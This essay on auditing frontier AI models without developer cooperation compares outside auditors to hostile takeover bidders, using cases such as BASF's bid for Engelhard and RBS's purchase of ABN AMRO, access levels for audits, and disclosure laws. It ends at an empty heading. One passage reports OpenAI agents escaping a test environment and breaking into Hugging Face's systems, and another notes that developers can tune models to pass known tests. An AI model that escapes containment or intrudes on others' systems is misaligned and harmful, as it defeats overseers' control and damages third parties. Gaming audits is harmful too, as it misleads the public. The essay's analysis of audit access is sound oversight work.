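# Hostile takeovers as a model for auditing frontier AI without the developer's cooperation

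## How is an outside auditor of an AI model like a hostile bidder?

A hostile takeover bid is an attempt to buy a company against its board's wishes. The board controls the company's internal records and usually has no duty to share them, so the bidder has to estimate the company's value from public information. Outside auditors of AI models often face a similar problem. They want to know what a model can do and whether its developer's safety claims are true, but the developer decides how much they see.

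An auditor can also be like a friendly bidder. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies routinely show secrets to potential acquirers under controlled terms, and argues that AI developers could do the same for auditors. An auditor who is refused this access is like a hostile bidder. Economists have measured how lack of access affects bidders. If it affects auditors in the same way, these results should help to show which questions about an AI model an outsider can settle without the developer's help.

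### Takeover bids and the books

In a takeover, one company, the bidder, buys another, the target. If the target's shares are publicly traded, the bidder can negotiate with the target's board, which then recommends the deal to shareholders, or bypass the board with a tender offer, a public offer to buy the shares from their holders at a stated price. A bid is friendly when the board backs it and hostile when the board tells shareholders to refuse. Most are friendly, at least in Britain, according to the takeover guide of Legal 500, a directory of law firms. In a recent hostile bid, a company called Peel Pepper offered 172.5p a share for the property company Harworth. Peel Pepper announced the bid with no substantive discussion beforehand, and Harworth's board unanimously rejected it the next day, according to Harworth Group's *Response to unsolicited offer* of 7 August 2026.

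Before committing to a price, a buyer normally examines the target's business, finances and legal position, a process called due diligence. According to RAPS's *Introduction to the Due Diligence Process*, the buyer sends a list of questions and requests, and the target replies with answers and documents, often through a "data room" that the buyer's advisers can search. In a friendly British bid, due diligence takes about two to six weeks.

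A hostile bidder gets no data room. Duane Morris' *Due Diligence in Singapore Public Takeovers* (2017), a law firm's guide, lists the sources that remain open to anyone: audited accounts, annual reports, half-yearly or quarterly results, stock exchange announcements and brokers' research. These are enough to estimate cash flow and the value of the main assets. But only a cooperative target will hand over the working papers behind the accounts, the key contracts, the property leases and the employment terms of senior executives. These records, together with internal management accounts and forecasts, are what people mean by "the books". They can contain unpleasant surprises, such as a joint-venture contract that forces a buy-out when the company changes hands, or a lease of government land under a factory that restricts any change of ownership.

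A target's board may have reasons other than concealment for refusing to show a bidder its books. In Britain and Singapore, a target that gives information to one bidder must give it to any other genuine bidder who asks, and that bidder may be a competitor. In Britain, this rule is also the only way for a hostile bidder to see the books, since it can demand whatever a rival bidder has been shown. Seeing the books can be awkward for the bidder as well. In Singapore, a bidder who learns price-sensitive facts must not deal in the target's shares until the target publishes them.

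One hostile bidder put a price on the information it lacked. In January 2006 the German chemical company BASF offered $37 a share for Engelhard, an American maker of catalysts, which was 23% above the market price. In a letter to Engelhard's board, BASF (2006) offered up to $1 more if the board would share information that justified it. The board refused, and BASF took its $37 offer directly to the shareholders. Engelhard later opened its books, and in April BASF raised its bid to $38, as it announced in *BASF's all-cash bid provides greater value and certainty than Engelhard's proposal* (2006). BASF added that no other party had valued the company above $38 either, even with full access. By BASF's account, then, the information in the books was worth less than 3% of the price, though BASF had good reason to keep that price down. The board finally agreed at $39, according to DW's *BASF Secures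 Majority Stake in Engelhard Share Capital*. The last dollar seems to have paid for the board's consent more than for anything BASF found in the books, though an outsider can't be sure.

"Hostile" and "friendly" are loose labels. The Engelhard bid began hostile and ended friendly, and Davies, Hopt and Ringe (2017) concede in *Control Transactions*, a chapter in a company-law textbook, that a particular bid may be hard to classify. A bidder's access to information also comes in degrees. The Canadian retailer Couche-Tard signed a non-disclosure agreement with Seven & i, the Japanese owner of 7-Eleven, and then dropped its $47 billion bid in 2025. Couche-Tard complained that the due diligence it was allowed, including two tightly constrained meetings with management, had been "negligible" (The Nation, *Couche-Tard scraps $47 billion bid for Japan's Seven & i*). Despite the agreement, it had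 learned little more than a hostile bidder would.

### Frontier models and what an auditor checks

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of ability tests. The core of such a system is a model, which consists mostly of weights, a very large collection of numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Training, an automatic procedure, runs the model on enormous quantities of text and other material and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the output scores better. Engineers choose the material, the procedure and the scoring, but they do not write the rules by which the finished model answers a question, the way a programmer writes the rules of a payroll system.

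Unlike a company's books, a model's weights are not records that people wrote for others to read. A developer can have all of the weights and still be unable to tell from them what the model will do.

An outside auditor, in the broad sense, is anyone who examines a developer's model or safety practices without working for the developer. Brundage and colleagues reserve "frontier AI auditing" for work that rests on deep access to non-public information, so an outsider whom the developer shuts out can only do what they call assessing. The broad sense is more useful for asking what an auditor loses by being shut out.

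An outside auditor would want to check a model's abilities, its dispositions, its safeguards, and the truth of the developer's claims. Abilities include whether the model can break into a protected computer network. Dispositions are what the model tends to do without being told to, such as giving false reports of its own work. Safeguards are the training or filters that stop users from getting the model to do harmful things it may be able to do. Most public claims are in the system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities, risks and tests. Brundage and colleagues liken it to a company's financial statements. They also distinguish evaluation, which measures a property of a system or a company, from verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true. An outsider may be able to measure how often a model refuses dangerous requests but be unable to confirm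 how much computing power went into training it.

### Four kinds of access

The usual terms for an auditor's level of access come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adapts them to AI and adds another.

With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. This suits a question like "Does the model treat two groups of people differently?", because the auditor can send thousands of matched requests and compare the answers. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) found in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that, for this type of question, extra queries and computing power helped an auditor more than deeper access to the model's internals did. However, their models were small classifiers, not frontier systems.

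With grey-box access, the auditor also gets some internal signals, commonly the probability that the model gave to each possible next word. These show how close the model came to giving a different answer. They can distinguish a nearly certain refusal from one that narrowly beat compliance, a difference that would be useful to an attacker but isn't visible in the model's output.

White-box access lets an auditor examine a model's weights and all its internal activity, and retrain the model. The auditor can find out whether a dangerous ability is absent or only dormant by retraining the model a little and seeing whether the ability comes back. Auditors do not need their own copy of the model for this. Under what Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access, they can run any analysis they like but cannot take the weights away.

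Casper and colleagues coined the term "outside-the-box access" for access to material about the model: training data, code, documentation, logs, the results of internal tests, and conversations with staff. With this access, an auditor can check directly whether the test questions appeared in the training data by searching it. If they did, a high score may reflect memory rather than ability.

Grey-box access includes everything in black-box access, and white-box access includes everything in both. Outside-the-box access is separate, since an auditor could have the weights without the documents, or the reverse. Writers define these categories differently, so readers learn little from the term "grey-box audit" unless the auditor specifies what the access included. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) defines grey-box access as the logs, prompts and records of a system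 in use, with no view into the model, which is roughly what a business has when it runs somebody else's model. Brundage and colleagues classify custom retraining as outside-the-box access, while Casper and colleagues classify it as white-box access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) bases its three proposed access levels for European rules on the same terms.

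*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that, in practice, external researchers mostly have black-box access and the developer's own teams mostly have white-box access. It also cautions that nobody sees everything, since users run into behaviour that never came up in the developer's tests. Some outsiders get access between these two levels, comparable to Couche-Tard's two meetings. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers investigated. Goyal and colleagues recount that the investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance, and could not query the main model involved.

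### The two cases side by side

| | Hostile bidder | Outside auditor without the developer's cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the information | The target's board and managers | The developer |
| What is public | Audited accounts, annual reports, stock-exchange announcements, brokers' research | The system card, published policies and research, and the released model, which anyone can query |
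| What the insider withholds | Management accounts, contracts, leases, forecasts | Weights, training data, code, logs, unpublished test results, unreleased models |
| What the outsider must decide | Whether to bid, and at what price | Whether the developer's claims are true and the model is safe enough for a given use |
| Who bears the cost of a mistake | Mainly the bidder and its shareholders, who overpay | Mainly users and the public |

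AI developers and takeover targets have fairly similar motives for withholding information. Developers cite trade secrets and privacy, and their worry has some basis, since Goyal and colleagues note that even ordinary query access can be enough to extract training data or train an imitation of the model.

The comparison is weaker in the bottom two rows. A bidder who cannot see the books can allow for the uncertainty by offering less, as BASF did, or by paying in its own shares, so that the target's shareholders carry part of the loss if the price proves too high. An auditor has no equivalent. The closest option is to publish how much access the audit had, which Casper and colleagues think readers need in order to interpret any result. The consequences of a wrong verdict also fall largely on people who took no part in the audit.

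A hostile bidder cannot run the target company ten thousand times under different conditions to see what happens, but an outside auditor can do nearly that with a released model. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) gives this as a main reason that AI systems are well suited to black-box audits. It also treats the results as a guaranteed guide to behaviour in practice, which is too strong. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer who knows the test can adjust the model's answers on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw. An outside auditor also cannot query a model that the developer uses internally and has never released.

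### What the insider knows, and what nobody knows

*Target's earnings quality and bidders' takeover decisions* (Raman, Shivakumar and Tamayo, 2013), a study of American takeovers from 1977 to 2005, distinguishes two kinds of information that an outsider can lack. Asymmetric uncertainty is about what the target's managers know and the bidder does not, while symmetric uncertainty is about what neither knows.

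Suppose the target makes industrial catalysts, and its largest customer can end its contract if the company changes hands. The managers know this and the hostile bidder doesn't, so the uncertainty is asymmetric, and reading the contract would resolve it. The company is also spending heavily on a new catalyst, and nobody, including the chief scientist, knows whether it will work, so that uncertainty is symmetric. A friendly bidder can read every laboratory report and learn more about the research, but still won't know whether the catalyst will work. This is why Raman and colleagues hold that negotiation can partly resolve asymmetric uncertainty but is unlikely to resolve the symmetric kind.

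Suppose the developer ran an internal test in which the model helped with a cyberattack, and left the result out of the system card. This information is asymmetric because the developer has the result in a file the auditor cannot open. Now suppose a user gives the model a combination of instructions that no one has ever tried. Neither the developer nor the auditor knows what the model will do, even though only the developer has the weights. Casper and colleagues observe that a system has far too many possible inputs for anyone to understand it completely by trying them.

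If the distinction carries over from takeovers, an outside auditor should be at a large disadvantage where uncertainty is asymmetric and a small one where it is symmetric. This disadvantage, the outsider's handicap, is the difference between what an outsider can establish and what someone with full access can. An outside auditor should do badly at establishing what is in the training data or what unpublished tests found, but nearly as well as the developer at predicting how a released model will behave in a situation new to both.

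If the comparison holds, an outside auditor is at a disadvantage only over facts that the developer knows and the auditor doesn't. That prediction could be wrong in two ways. The disadvantage would be smaller if an outsider could recover information the developer meant to keep private by clever querying, as researchers have done with training data. It would be larger if access revealed facts that the developer didn't know either, which seems the more serious problem. A company's files can't settle most of what both bidder and target are uncertain about, such as next year's economy. But much of what nobody knows about a model lies in its weights, where someone with access could look for it. An auditor who retrains a model and finds a dormant ability, for example, may have found something the developer never knew was there. Audits in which teams with different access investigate the same question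 could test the prediction, especially those where the team with more access found something that was not already in the developer's files.

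## What can a hostile bidder learn, and what are the books worth?

The comparison between bidders and auditors is useful only if it describes bidders correctly. A bidder who can't see the books should do badly on questions the target's managers can answer, but about as well as anyone when nobody knows the answer. Prices, court cases and occasional official inquiries from past takeovers provide a fair amount of evidence on both points.

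### What an outsider can see

In 2007 the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) set out to buy ABN AMRO, a Dutch bank whose board preferred a merger with Barclays. RBS staff read the accounts and brokers' research that any bidder can get, as well as ABN AMRO's prospectuses, regulatory filings and investor presentations, and reports by credit-rating agencies. They also checked company, legal and property records, and industry tables of who had taken part in which deals. This list comes from *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011), a report by the Financial Services Authority, the British regulator at the time, on why RBS needed a government rescue.

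An American target discloses more, because listed companies there must file their most important contracts with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Lawsuits sometimes reveal internal letters that a company would never have published. Customers can tell a bidder whether the products work and whether they plan to order again. Former employees know how the company is run, although many have signed confidentiality agreements and their knowledge goes out of date.

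A bidder can also learn from the share price, which reflects the guesses of everyone who trades the shares. Raman and colleagues point out that the price already includes a discount for doubtful accounts. They add that a bidder from the target's own industry starts out knowing much more than other outsiders. It meets the target's managers at conferences, tracks the company as a competitor, and knows from its own business what drives profits and what tends to go wrong.

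The information hidden from a hostile bidder is mostly what managers expect and how good the company's assets are. A company that sells in large, irregular lots has uneven cash flows, so it looks risky from its accounts. Its managers may find the same cash flows quite predictable, because they can see the order book and the production schedule. RBS could not find out whether ABN AMRO managed its risks properly or how sound its structured credit was. These complicated securities, built from other people's loans and mortgages, mattered a great deal a year later.

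### Bidding against someone who knows

If neither side had the information, a bidder could guess the average and be too high about as often as too low. In a takeover, though, the seller may know the answer, and it decides whether to sell.

Samuelson and Bazerman (1984), in *The winner's curse in bilateral negotiations*, studied this problem by asking subjects what a bidder should offer for a company that is drilling for oil. Thaler (1988) reprints the puzzle in *The Winner's Curse*. Under the present owner, a share is worth anything from $0 to $100, depending on what the drill finds, and every value is equally likely. The company is always worth 50% more to the bidder, who would run it better. The bidder must name a price now, but the owner will know the drilling result before answering and will accept any price that at least matches the company's value under present management.

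If the owner accepts an offer of $60, the bidder loses $15 on average. The owner accepts only if the company is worth $60 or less, and those values average $30, which is $45 to the bidder. Most people instead reason that the company is worth $50 on average, and therefore $75 to the bidder, so they expect an offer of about $60 to leave a profit for both sides.

The same thing happens at any price b up to $100. The owner accepts only when the value lies between 0 and b, where the average is b/2, so the bidder's average profit on an accepted offer is:

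1.5 × b/2 − b = −0.25b

The owner accepts with probability b/100, so the average loss over all offers, including refused ones, is b²/400, or $9 for the $60 bid. The bidder therefore does best by offering nothing, even though the company is always worth more to the bidder than to its owner. If the bidder could multiply the company's value by k, the average profit on an accepted offer would be (k/2 − 1)b, so the bidder would have to double the value, not just raise it by 50%, to break even.

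Now suppose that the owner also has to answer before the drilling result comes in. The bidder knows no more than before, but the owner now compares the offer with the average of $50, and the bidder compares it with $75, so any price from $50 to $75 suits both (assuming that neither minds the gamble). They could also trade if both knew the result, at a price between the value and one and a half times the value. In both cases the sale creates an average of $25 a share for the two sides to divide, and the deal collapses only when one side knows the result and the other doesn't.

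Most people miss this. In the original experiments, more than 90% of subjects made a positive bid, and most bid between $50 and $75, whether or not real money was at stake. Thaler also describes a later experiment in which 69 business students played the game 20 times, learning after each round what the company had been worth and how much they had made or lost. Five learned to bid a dollar or less. Among the rest, the average bid rose over the last few rounds.

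People still overbid when there is no owner to misjudge. *The Origin of the Winner's Curse* (Charness and Levin, 2007) showed this by replacing the owner with 100 face-down cards on a screen. Subjects named a bid and then picked a card. If the bid was at least as high as the number on the card, they paid the bid and received one and a half times the number. When Charness and Levin offered the equivalent choices as plain lotteries, with the odds and prizes written out, about 80% chose correctly. So people seem to have trouble working out what a company must be worth if their offer for it succeeds. An auditor reading documents that a developer chose to release has to make the same kind of inference, since the developer might have held back anything worse.

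The puzzle fits a private sale better than a hostile bid. In a tender offer, shareholders decide whether to sell, and most of them have read the same accounts as the bidder, so a hostile bid is closer to the version in which nobody knows the drilling result. The fit isn't perfect, because the board does know more and advises the shareholders. But when the board tells them to refuse, they can't easily tell whether it is protecting an undervalued company or its members' jobs. A hostile bidder may therefore be safer from this trap than a bidder who negotiates with a well-informed board that won't open the books.

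A hostile bidder can still overpay when it competes with rivals. Thaler describes 48 auctions in which business students bid for jars of coins and other small objects, each jar worth $8. The students' average guess was $5.13, yet the average winning bid was $10.01, because the winner tends to be whoever guessed too high. This is the usual meaning of "the winner's curse", and it can happen even when the seller knows no more than the bidders. RBS and its partners offered 13.7% more than Barclays, although they had received the same confidential material.

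### How bidders protect themselves

There is surprisingly little evidence that bidders protect themselves against what they can't learn about a target by offering less. *Information Asymmetry in the Takeover Market* (Cheng, Li and Tong, 2008) examined 1,612 acquisitions of listed companies between 1985 and 2006. It rated each target's opacity by how few analysts followed it, how inaccurate their forecasts were, how much those forecasts disagreed, and how wide the gap was between dealers' buying and selling prices. Bidders paid higher premiums over the market price for more opaque targets.

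Cheng and colleagues explain this by arguing that ordinary investors mark down an opaque company even more than a bidder does, since a bidder has more reason and more means to investigate. They can't observe this directly, because nobody can look up the price that a fully informed bidder would have paid, but some invented figures show how it could work. Suppose two companies would each be worth $100 a share to a bidder who knew everything. The transparent one trades at $80 and the bidder offers the full $100, a premium of 25%. The opaque one trades at $60. The bidder deducts $10 for what it can't see and offers $90, a premium of 50%. The bidder offers less for the opaque company but looks more generous by the usual measure. A high premium is therefore poor evidence that a bidder wasn't worried.

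Paying in shares also reduces a bidder's loss if it overpays. Suppose a bidder worth $100 million pays $100 million for a target that turns out to be worth only $60 million. If the bidder paid cash, its shareholders lose $40 million. If it paid by issuing new shares, its original shareholders and the target's shareholders each own half of a combined company worth $160 million, so each group bears $20 million of the loss.

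Paying in shares ought to appeal most to a hostile bidder, who knows least about the target. Raman and colleagues found that bidders who negotiated paid a larger part of the price in shares when the target's accounts were poor. Among bids made without negotiation, they found no such pattern in the full sample and only a weak one when the two companies came from different industries. Unnegotiated bids were also 23 percentage points more likely to be entirely in cash, at about 65% against 42% of negotiated ones. Raman and colleagues suspect that cash works better as a signal of confidence in a contested bid. If so, hostile bidders often kept the risk themselves because they needed to win, even though they had the most reason to share it.

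A bidder can also attach conditions. BASF's 2006 offer for the catalyst maker Engelhard required that holders of a majority of the shares accept, that nothing seriously damaging happen to the company, and that the board remove its "poison pill", a defence that makes a hostile purchase ruinously expensive. RBS had a clause that let it withdraw after a "material adverse change". When credit markets began to seize up in the late summer of 2007, its board took legal advice on whether it could use the clause to get the price down, then went ahead anyway. Such clauses mainly protect against what goes wrong after the offer, and help much less with an existing problem that the bidder couldn't see.

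Finally, a bidder can give up, as Couche-Tard did with Seven & i. It had proposed 2,600 yen a share, 47.6% above the price before news of its interest, according to the letter reprinted in TipRanks' *Alimentation Couche-Tard withdraws takeover proposal for Seven & i*. It was willing to propose that price based on public information, but not to commit itself. Retail TouchPoints' *Alimentation Couche-Tard Abandons 7-11 Acquisition, Blames 'Lack of Constructive Engagement'* (2025) reports that Couche-Tard withdrew in July 2025, two months after the companies signed confidentiality agreements, and blamed a lack of data.

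The two sides disagree about whose fault this was. NACS's *Couche-Tard Withdraws Proposal to Acquire Seven & i* (2025) reports that Couche-Tard accused Seven & i's board of "obfuscation and delay", and that Seven & i replied that Couche-Tard had ended the talks unilaterally. They had also disagreed about what was for sale. The Nation reported that Couche-Tard had suggested buying everything outside Japan and 40% of the Japanese business as an alternative to a full purchase, while Seven & i had offered its international business in return for a stake in Couche-Tard. The missing data may have ended the bid, or it may have been the most presentable reason for leaving a negotiation that was making no progress.

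### A dollar for the books

BASF's bid for Engelhard puts a price on inside information. BASF offered $37 a share, raised its offer to $38 after reading the books, and closed at $39. At $37 the whole company cost about $4.9 billion, so each extra dollar a share added about $130 million.

The second dollar seems to be the cost of bargaining, since DW describes it as an attempt to secure an amicable deal. The first dollar is less clearly the value of the information.

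It is less clear why BASF added the first dollar, going from $37 to $38. It had named $38 as its ceiling in January, before it had seen the books, and in April it offered exactly that. The books may have justified the full dollar, but a buyer who was prepared to pay $38 from the start, and wanted something in return for the extra dollar, would have done the same. The $38 was also conditional on a negotiated merger, while the $37 offer remained open to shareholders directly, so BASF was paying the extra dollar at least partly for the board's agreement.

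The information was therefore worth between nothing and $1 a share, or at most about a seventh of the premium over the market price. That range covers only the value of good news, because BASF had promised to pay more if the news was good but had not threatened to pay less if it was bad. BASF was also a chemical company buying another one, so it probably needed the books less than most bidders would.

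### Evidence from 4,716 bids

Finding out whether BASF was typical requires a measure of how much outsiders can learn from a company's published accounts. Raman and colleagues based theirs on the difference between reported profit and cash. Profit includes estimates, such as sales that customers haven't yet paid for, and in good accounts those estimates track the cash that comes in and goes out. For each target, they measured how erratically the estimates departed from cash flows over about five years. The more erratic the departures, the less outsiders could learn from the accounts.

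Raman and colleagues then looked at 4,716 bids for listed American companies. They classed 10.8% as non-negotiated, meaning that the bid was hostile or came as a surprise to the board, so the bidder had probably not seen the books. With other features of the target held constant, the chance that a bid would be non-negotiated was 6.82% for a target with poor accounts (at the 10th percentile of quality) and 11.25% for one with good accounts (at the 90th). Of everything they tested, only the target's size made a bigger difference. Bidders are evidently more willing to bid without seeing the books when the published accounts are good.

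Poor accounts could reflect asymmetric uncertainty, which negotiation can reduce, or symmetric uncertainty, which it can't. To separate the two, Raman and colleagues compared bidders from the target's own industry, who should already know much of what its managers know, with bidders from other industries. Going from poor accounts to good ones raised the chance of a non-negotiated bid by 5.50 percentage points for bidders from other industries, but by only 0.39 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero, for those from the same industry. This would be expected if poor accounts lead bidders to negotiate because of asymmetric uncertainty, although only 769 of the bids came from the target's own industry.

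Their second test gave less clear results. They used the gap between dealers' buying and selling prices as a sign of asymmetric uncertainty, since dealers widen it when they fear trading against people who know more, and disagreement among analysts as a sign of symmetric uncertainty. Asymmetric uncertainty was again clearly linked to whether bidders negotiated, while symmetric uncertainty was only weakly linked. Both seemed to matter to the price in negotiated deals, but symmetric uncertainty went with higher premiums in negotiated bids and lower premiums in the others. Raman and colleagues call this puzzling and leave it unresolved. There is therefore better evidence that the distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty explains when bidders want the books than that it explains what they pay after reading them.

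The average premium was about 50% with or without negotiation. The difference was 1.4 percentage points by one measure and 0.3 by another, and either could easily be due to chance. Taken alone, this would suggest that the books are worth nothing.

But the bidders who didn't see the books had tended to choose companies they could understand without them. The sample also leaves out bids that were never made. When a friendly bidder sees the books and finds a serious problem, it usually withdraws quietly and no premium is recorded, so the remaining cases are mostly those in which the books held good news. The premiums are consistent with this. When the quality of a target's accounts was one standard deviation below average, the premium was 3.65 percentage points higher, and the effect came from the negotiated bids. Bidders who saw the books apparently found reasons to pay more when outsiders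 could learn little from the accounts.

So the prices of completed bids hardly reflect the most valuable use of the books, which is to stop a bad purchase. The outside auditor of an AI model also lacks the hostile bidder's freedom to choose an easy target, because the developers who publish least may be the ones who most need checking.

### Two folders and a CD

RBS bought ABN AMRO, a company it could not assess from outside. On 26 April 2007 it sent ABN AMRO a detailed request for information. Three days later it received "two lever arch folders" and a CD, the same material that Barclays had been given access to, plus an online data room for LaSalle, an American subsidiary. RBS's staff met some ABN AMRO managers and learned little more. On 3 May they told RBS's directors that most teams had found "no show stoppers", and the directors voted unanimously to bid.

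RBS had wanted ABN AMRO mainly for LaSalle. ABN AMRO sold LaSalle to Bank of America, but RBS and its two partners, Santander and Fortis, went ahead with the bid. They completed the purchase in October for €71.1 billion, then the largest bank takeover in history. They had raised the cash portion of the offer from 79% to 93%, so RBS lost some of the protection that paying in shares would have provided. RBS borrowed most of its part of the cash, much of it for a year or less. A year later it depended on emergency loans from the Bank of England.

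The Financial Services Authority concluded that bidding on so little information could reasonably be criticised as "a gamble". It took no action against the directors, partly because they had done about as much due diligence as was normal in a contested takeover, and no code specified how much was enough. It also conceded that the board might still have gone ahead after full due diligence.

Within weeks, the finance professor J. R. Varma responded to that concession in *RBS and ABN Amro Due Diligence* (Varma, 2011). Varma argued that RBS had enough information but wrongly believed ABN AMRO's toxic assets were valuable, and that more documents would not have corrected the mistake. "Absent outright fraud", in Varma's view, a buyer can learn little about a large listed company by going through its files, and buying one on public filings alone is perfectly prudent. Varma cites Warren Buffett,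 who invested in General Electric and Goldman Sachs in 2008 using only public filings. The example is weaker than it looks, because Buffett bought preferred shares with a fixed dividend and the right to buy ordinary shares later, terms that protect an investor who can't see everything.

On the main point, though, the regulator's evidence supports Varma. RBS's finance chief, Guy Whittaker, told investigators that his colleagues had not seen the details of ABN AMRO's structured credit. He doubted the details would have worried them, because RBS held the same sort of assets and was not worried about those either. RBS later moved troubled credit assets from both banks into a single unit, which lost £3.2 billion in 2007 and £7.8 billion in 2008. About two-thirds of each year's losses came from assets that had originally been RBS's. RBS had every file on those assets and still misjudged them, as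 did much of the industry, which considered the safest-rated slices of these securities close to riskless. The uncertainty was symmetric, so opening ABN AMRO's books would not have resolved it.

Varma goes too far in claiming that all the major risks were clear without due diligence. ABN AMRO had come late to the market in these securities and held poorer ones, so it took proportionately larger losses on some of them. A careful look at the portfolio might have revealed the difference. RBS also believed that ABN AMRO was about to win approval to use its own models for calculating how much capital it needed. ABN AMRO withdrew the application in March 2008 and had no fallback plan, which added to the strain on RBS's capital. A bidder with proper access could have asked how the application was going. Insiders knew about these problems or could have found them, but the problems were smaller than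 the mistake that both banks shared.

RBS had also learned the wrong lesson from an earlier successful hostile bid. In 2000 it bought NatWest, a larger British bank, with no due diligence. Johnny Cameron, who chaired RBS's markets division, told investigators that almost all of the many surprises afterwards were pleasant, which "lulled us into a sense of complacency". One good result is weak evidence that a bidder can do without the books.

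### Fraud, and who pays

Varma's exception for fraud is large, and inside access doesn't always catch fraud. In 2011 the American computer company HP agreed to buy Autonomy, a British software company, for about $11 billion. The deal was friendly. Autonomy's board recommended it, and its managers took HP's questions. About a year later HP wrote off $8.8 billion and blamed more than $5 billion of that on false accounting at Autonomy. In 2022 the High Court in London found largely in HP's favour in its civil fraud case against Autonomy's former chief executive, Mike Lynch, and its former finance chief. An American jury acquitted Lynch of criminal charges in 2024. In 2025 the London court put HP's loss at roughly £700 million, about a tenth of what HP had paid and far less than it had claimed.

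A friendly bidder mostly reads what the target's managers have written or chosen to show. If the managers have falsified the accounts, reading more of them won't help much, and the bidder needs evidence the managers didn't produce, such as bank statements or a conversation with a customer who supposedly placed a large order. A developer's test reports are like a company's accounts, since an auditor who reads them depends on the people who wrote them. Because nobody wrote a model's weights to be read, they are closer to the bank statements.

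The regulator and Varma also disagree about what to do. The Financial Services Authority was content to let bidders for ordinary companies decide how much due diligence to do. If the purchase goes wrong, the bidder's shareholders lose money and can dismiss the board. A bank is different because its failure hurts people who had no part in the decision. The British government put £45.5 billion into RBS, and its stake was worth about £20 billion by the end of 2011. The regulator thought the recession that followed the banking crisis had cost the public more than that.

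It therefore suggested that large takeovers by banks should need official approval, with a strong presumption against contested ones. If a bank went ahead on limited due diligence, the regulator might require it to hold extra capital, possibly enough to deter the deal. Varma calls the whole idea misguided because RBS would have gone ahead even if it had seen more files. That is a good argument against making bidders read more files, but it has less force against the extra capital, which would absorb a loss whether ABN AMRO had concealed the cause or neither bank had understood it.

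## What do AI developers disclose, and can outsiders rely on it?

A hostile bidder can't see the target's books, but it can usually trust what the target has published. According to Hall's *United States*, a guide to American takeover law, companies with publicly traded shares generally have to file annual and quarterly reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), plus extra reports on events such as a major contract. The reports cover the same subjects each time, independent accountants audit the annual accounts, and investors can sue over false statements. AI developers also publish a lot about their models, but an auditor who relies on it has much less of this protection.

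### System cards and safety frameworks

Most frontier developers publish a system card when they release a model. They also publish a safety framework, a standing policy on which abilities the developer would treat as dangerous, how it tests for them and what safeguards it would add if it found them. Some developers disclose more. For example, one risk report from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a chapter on new chemical and biological weapons that covers the threat, the models concerned, the safeguards and the overall risk.

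Until 2026, American developers made these disclosures by choice. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. Developers also choose their own tests and how to run them, so an outsider can't compare two system cards line by line, as they could two balance sheets. Brundage and colleagues add that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, or whether the developer softened or withheld bad results.

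Nobody audits a system card the way an accountant audits annual accounts. Outside testers sometimes contribute results, but usually under a private contract, and the developer can influence when they test, what they test and what they publish. Brundage and colleagues think no audit can yet rule out serious deception by the developer. They also warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models. A company's 2025 accounts don't go out of date this way, because they describe only 2025.

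### Three disclosure laws

California, New York and the European Union have each made some disclosure compulsory. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, was the first such state law in America. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing changes that brought it closer to SB 53. The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets the European duties, and a Code of Practice published in July 2025 explains how developers can meet them. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must find another way to show the European Commission that it complies.

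| | Main duty | Maximum penalty for a false statement | Who checks | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, and a report on each model released | $1 million per violation | California's attorney general | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | Much the same | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat | New York's attorney general and a new state office | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
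| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Send a framework and a report on each model to the regulator, and publish summaries where necessary | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Commission's AI Office, with outside evaluators in some cases | The Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026 |

SB 53's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model. A system card counts as the required report, so the law largely made an existing practice mandatory and did little to standardise the results. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an official analysis of the bill, developers only have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, and the explanation doesn't have to meet any particular standard.

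The bill once required independent audits, starting in 2030 to give what the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called a "nascent industry" of AI auditors time to grow. Legislators dropped the audits to meet opponents' concerns, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes.

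Under *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2025), as reproduced by Counsel Stack, a large developer can also face the penalty for violating its own safety framework. This makes the framework more reliable than an ordinary corporate promise, but it also gives developers a reason to promise less, since a vague framework is hard to violate.

The ban on false statements exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that hides a bad test result could therefore break the law, but one that is honestly and reasonably wrong about its model does not. In the terms used for takeovers, the ban addresses asymmetric but not symmetric uncertainty.

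In Europe, the regulator sees far more than the public does. A developer that has signed the Code gives the AI Office its full framework and, by the time a model goes on the European market, a report on the model's risks and the reasons for releasing it. The public gets only summaries, and only as far as they are needed to assess or reduce the risks. The Code also has a standard form for describing a model, which is perhaps the nearest thing in AI to a standard set of accounts. The regulator has to request most of that information, and the public has no right to it. Developers must, however, publish a summary of their training data on an official template. The fines in the table also apply to a developer that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request from the Commission.

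The confidential documents help an outside auditor only indirectly. Publishing something false is riskier for a developer if a regulator has the full version, or can demand it and inspect the model.

### Which incidents count

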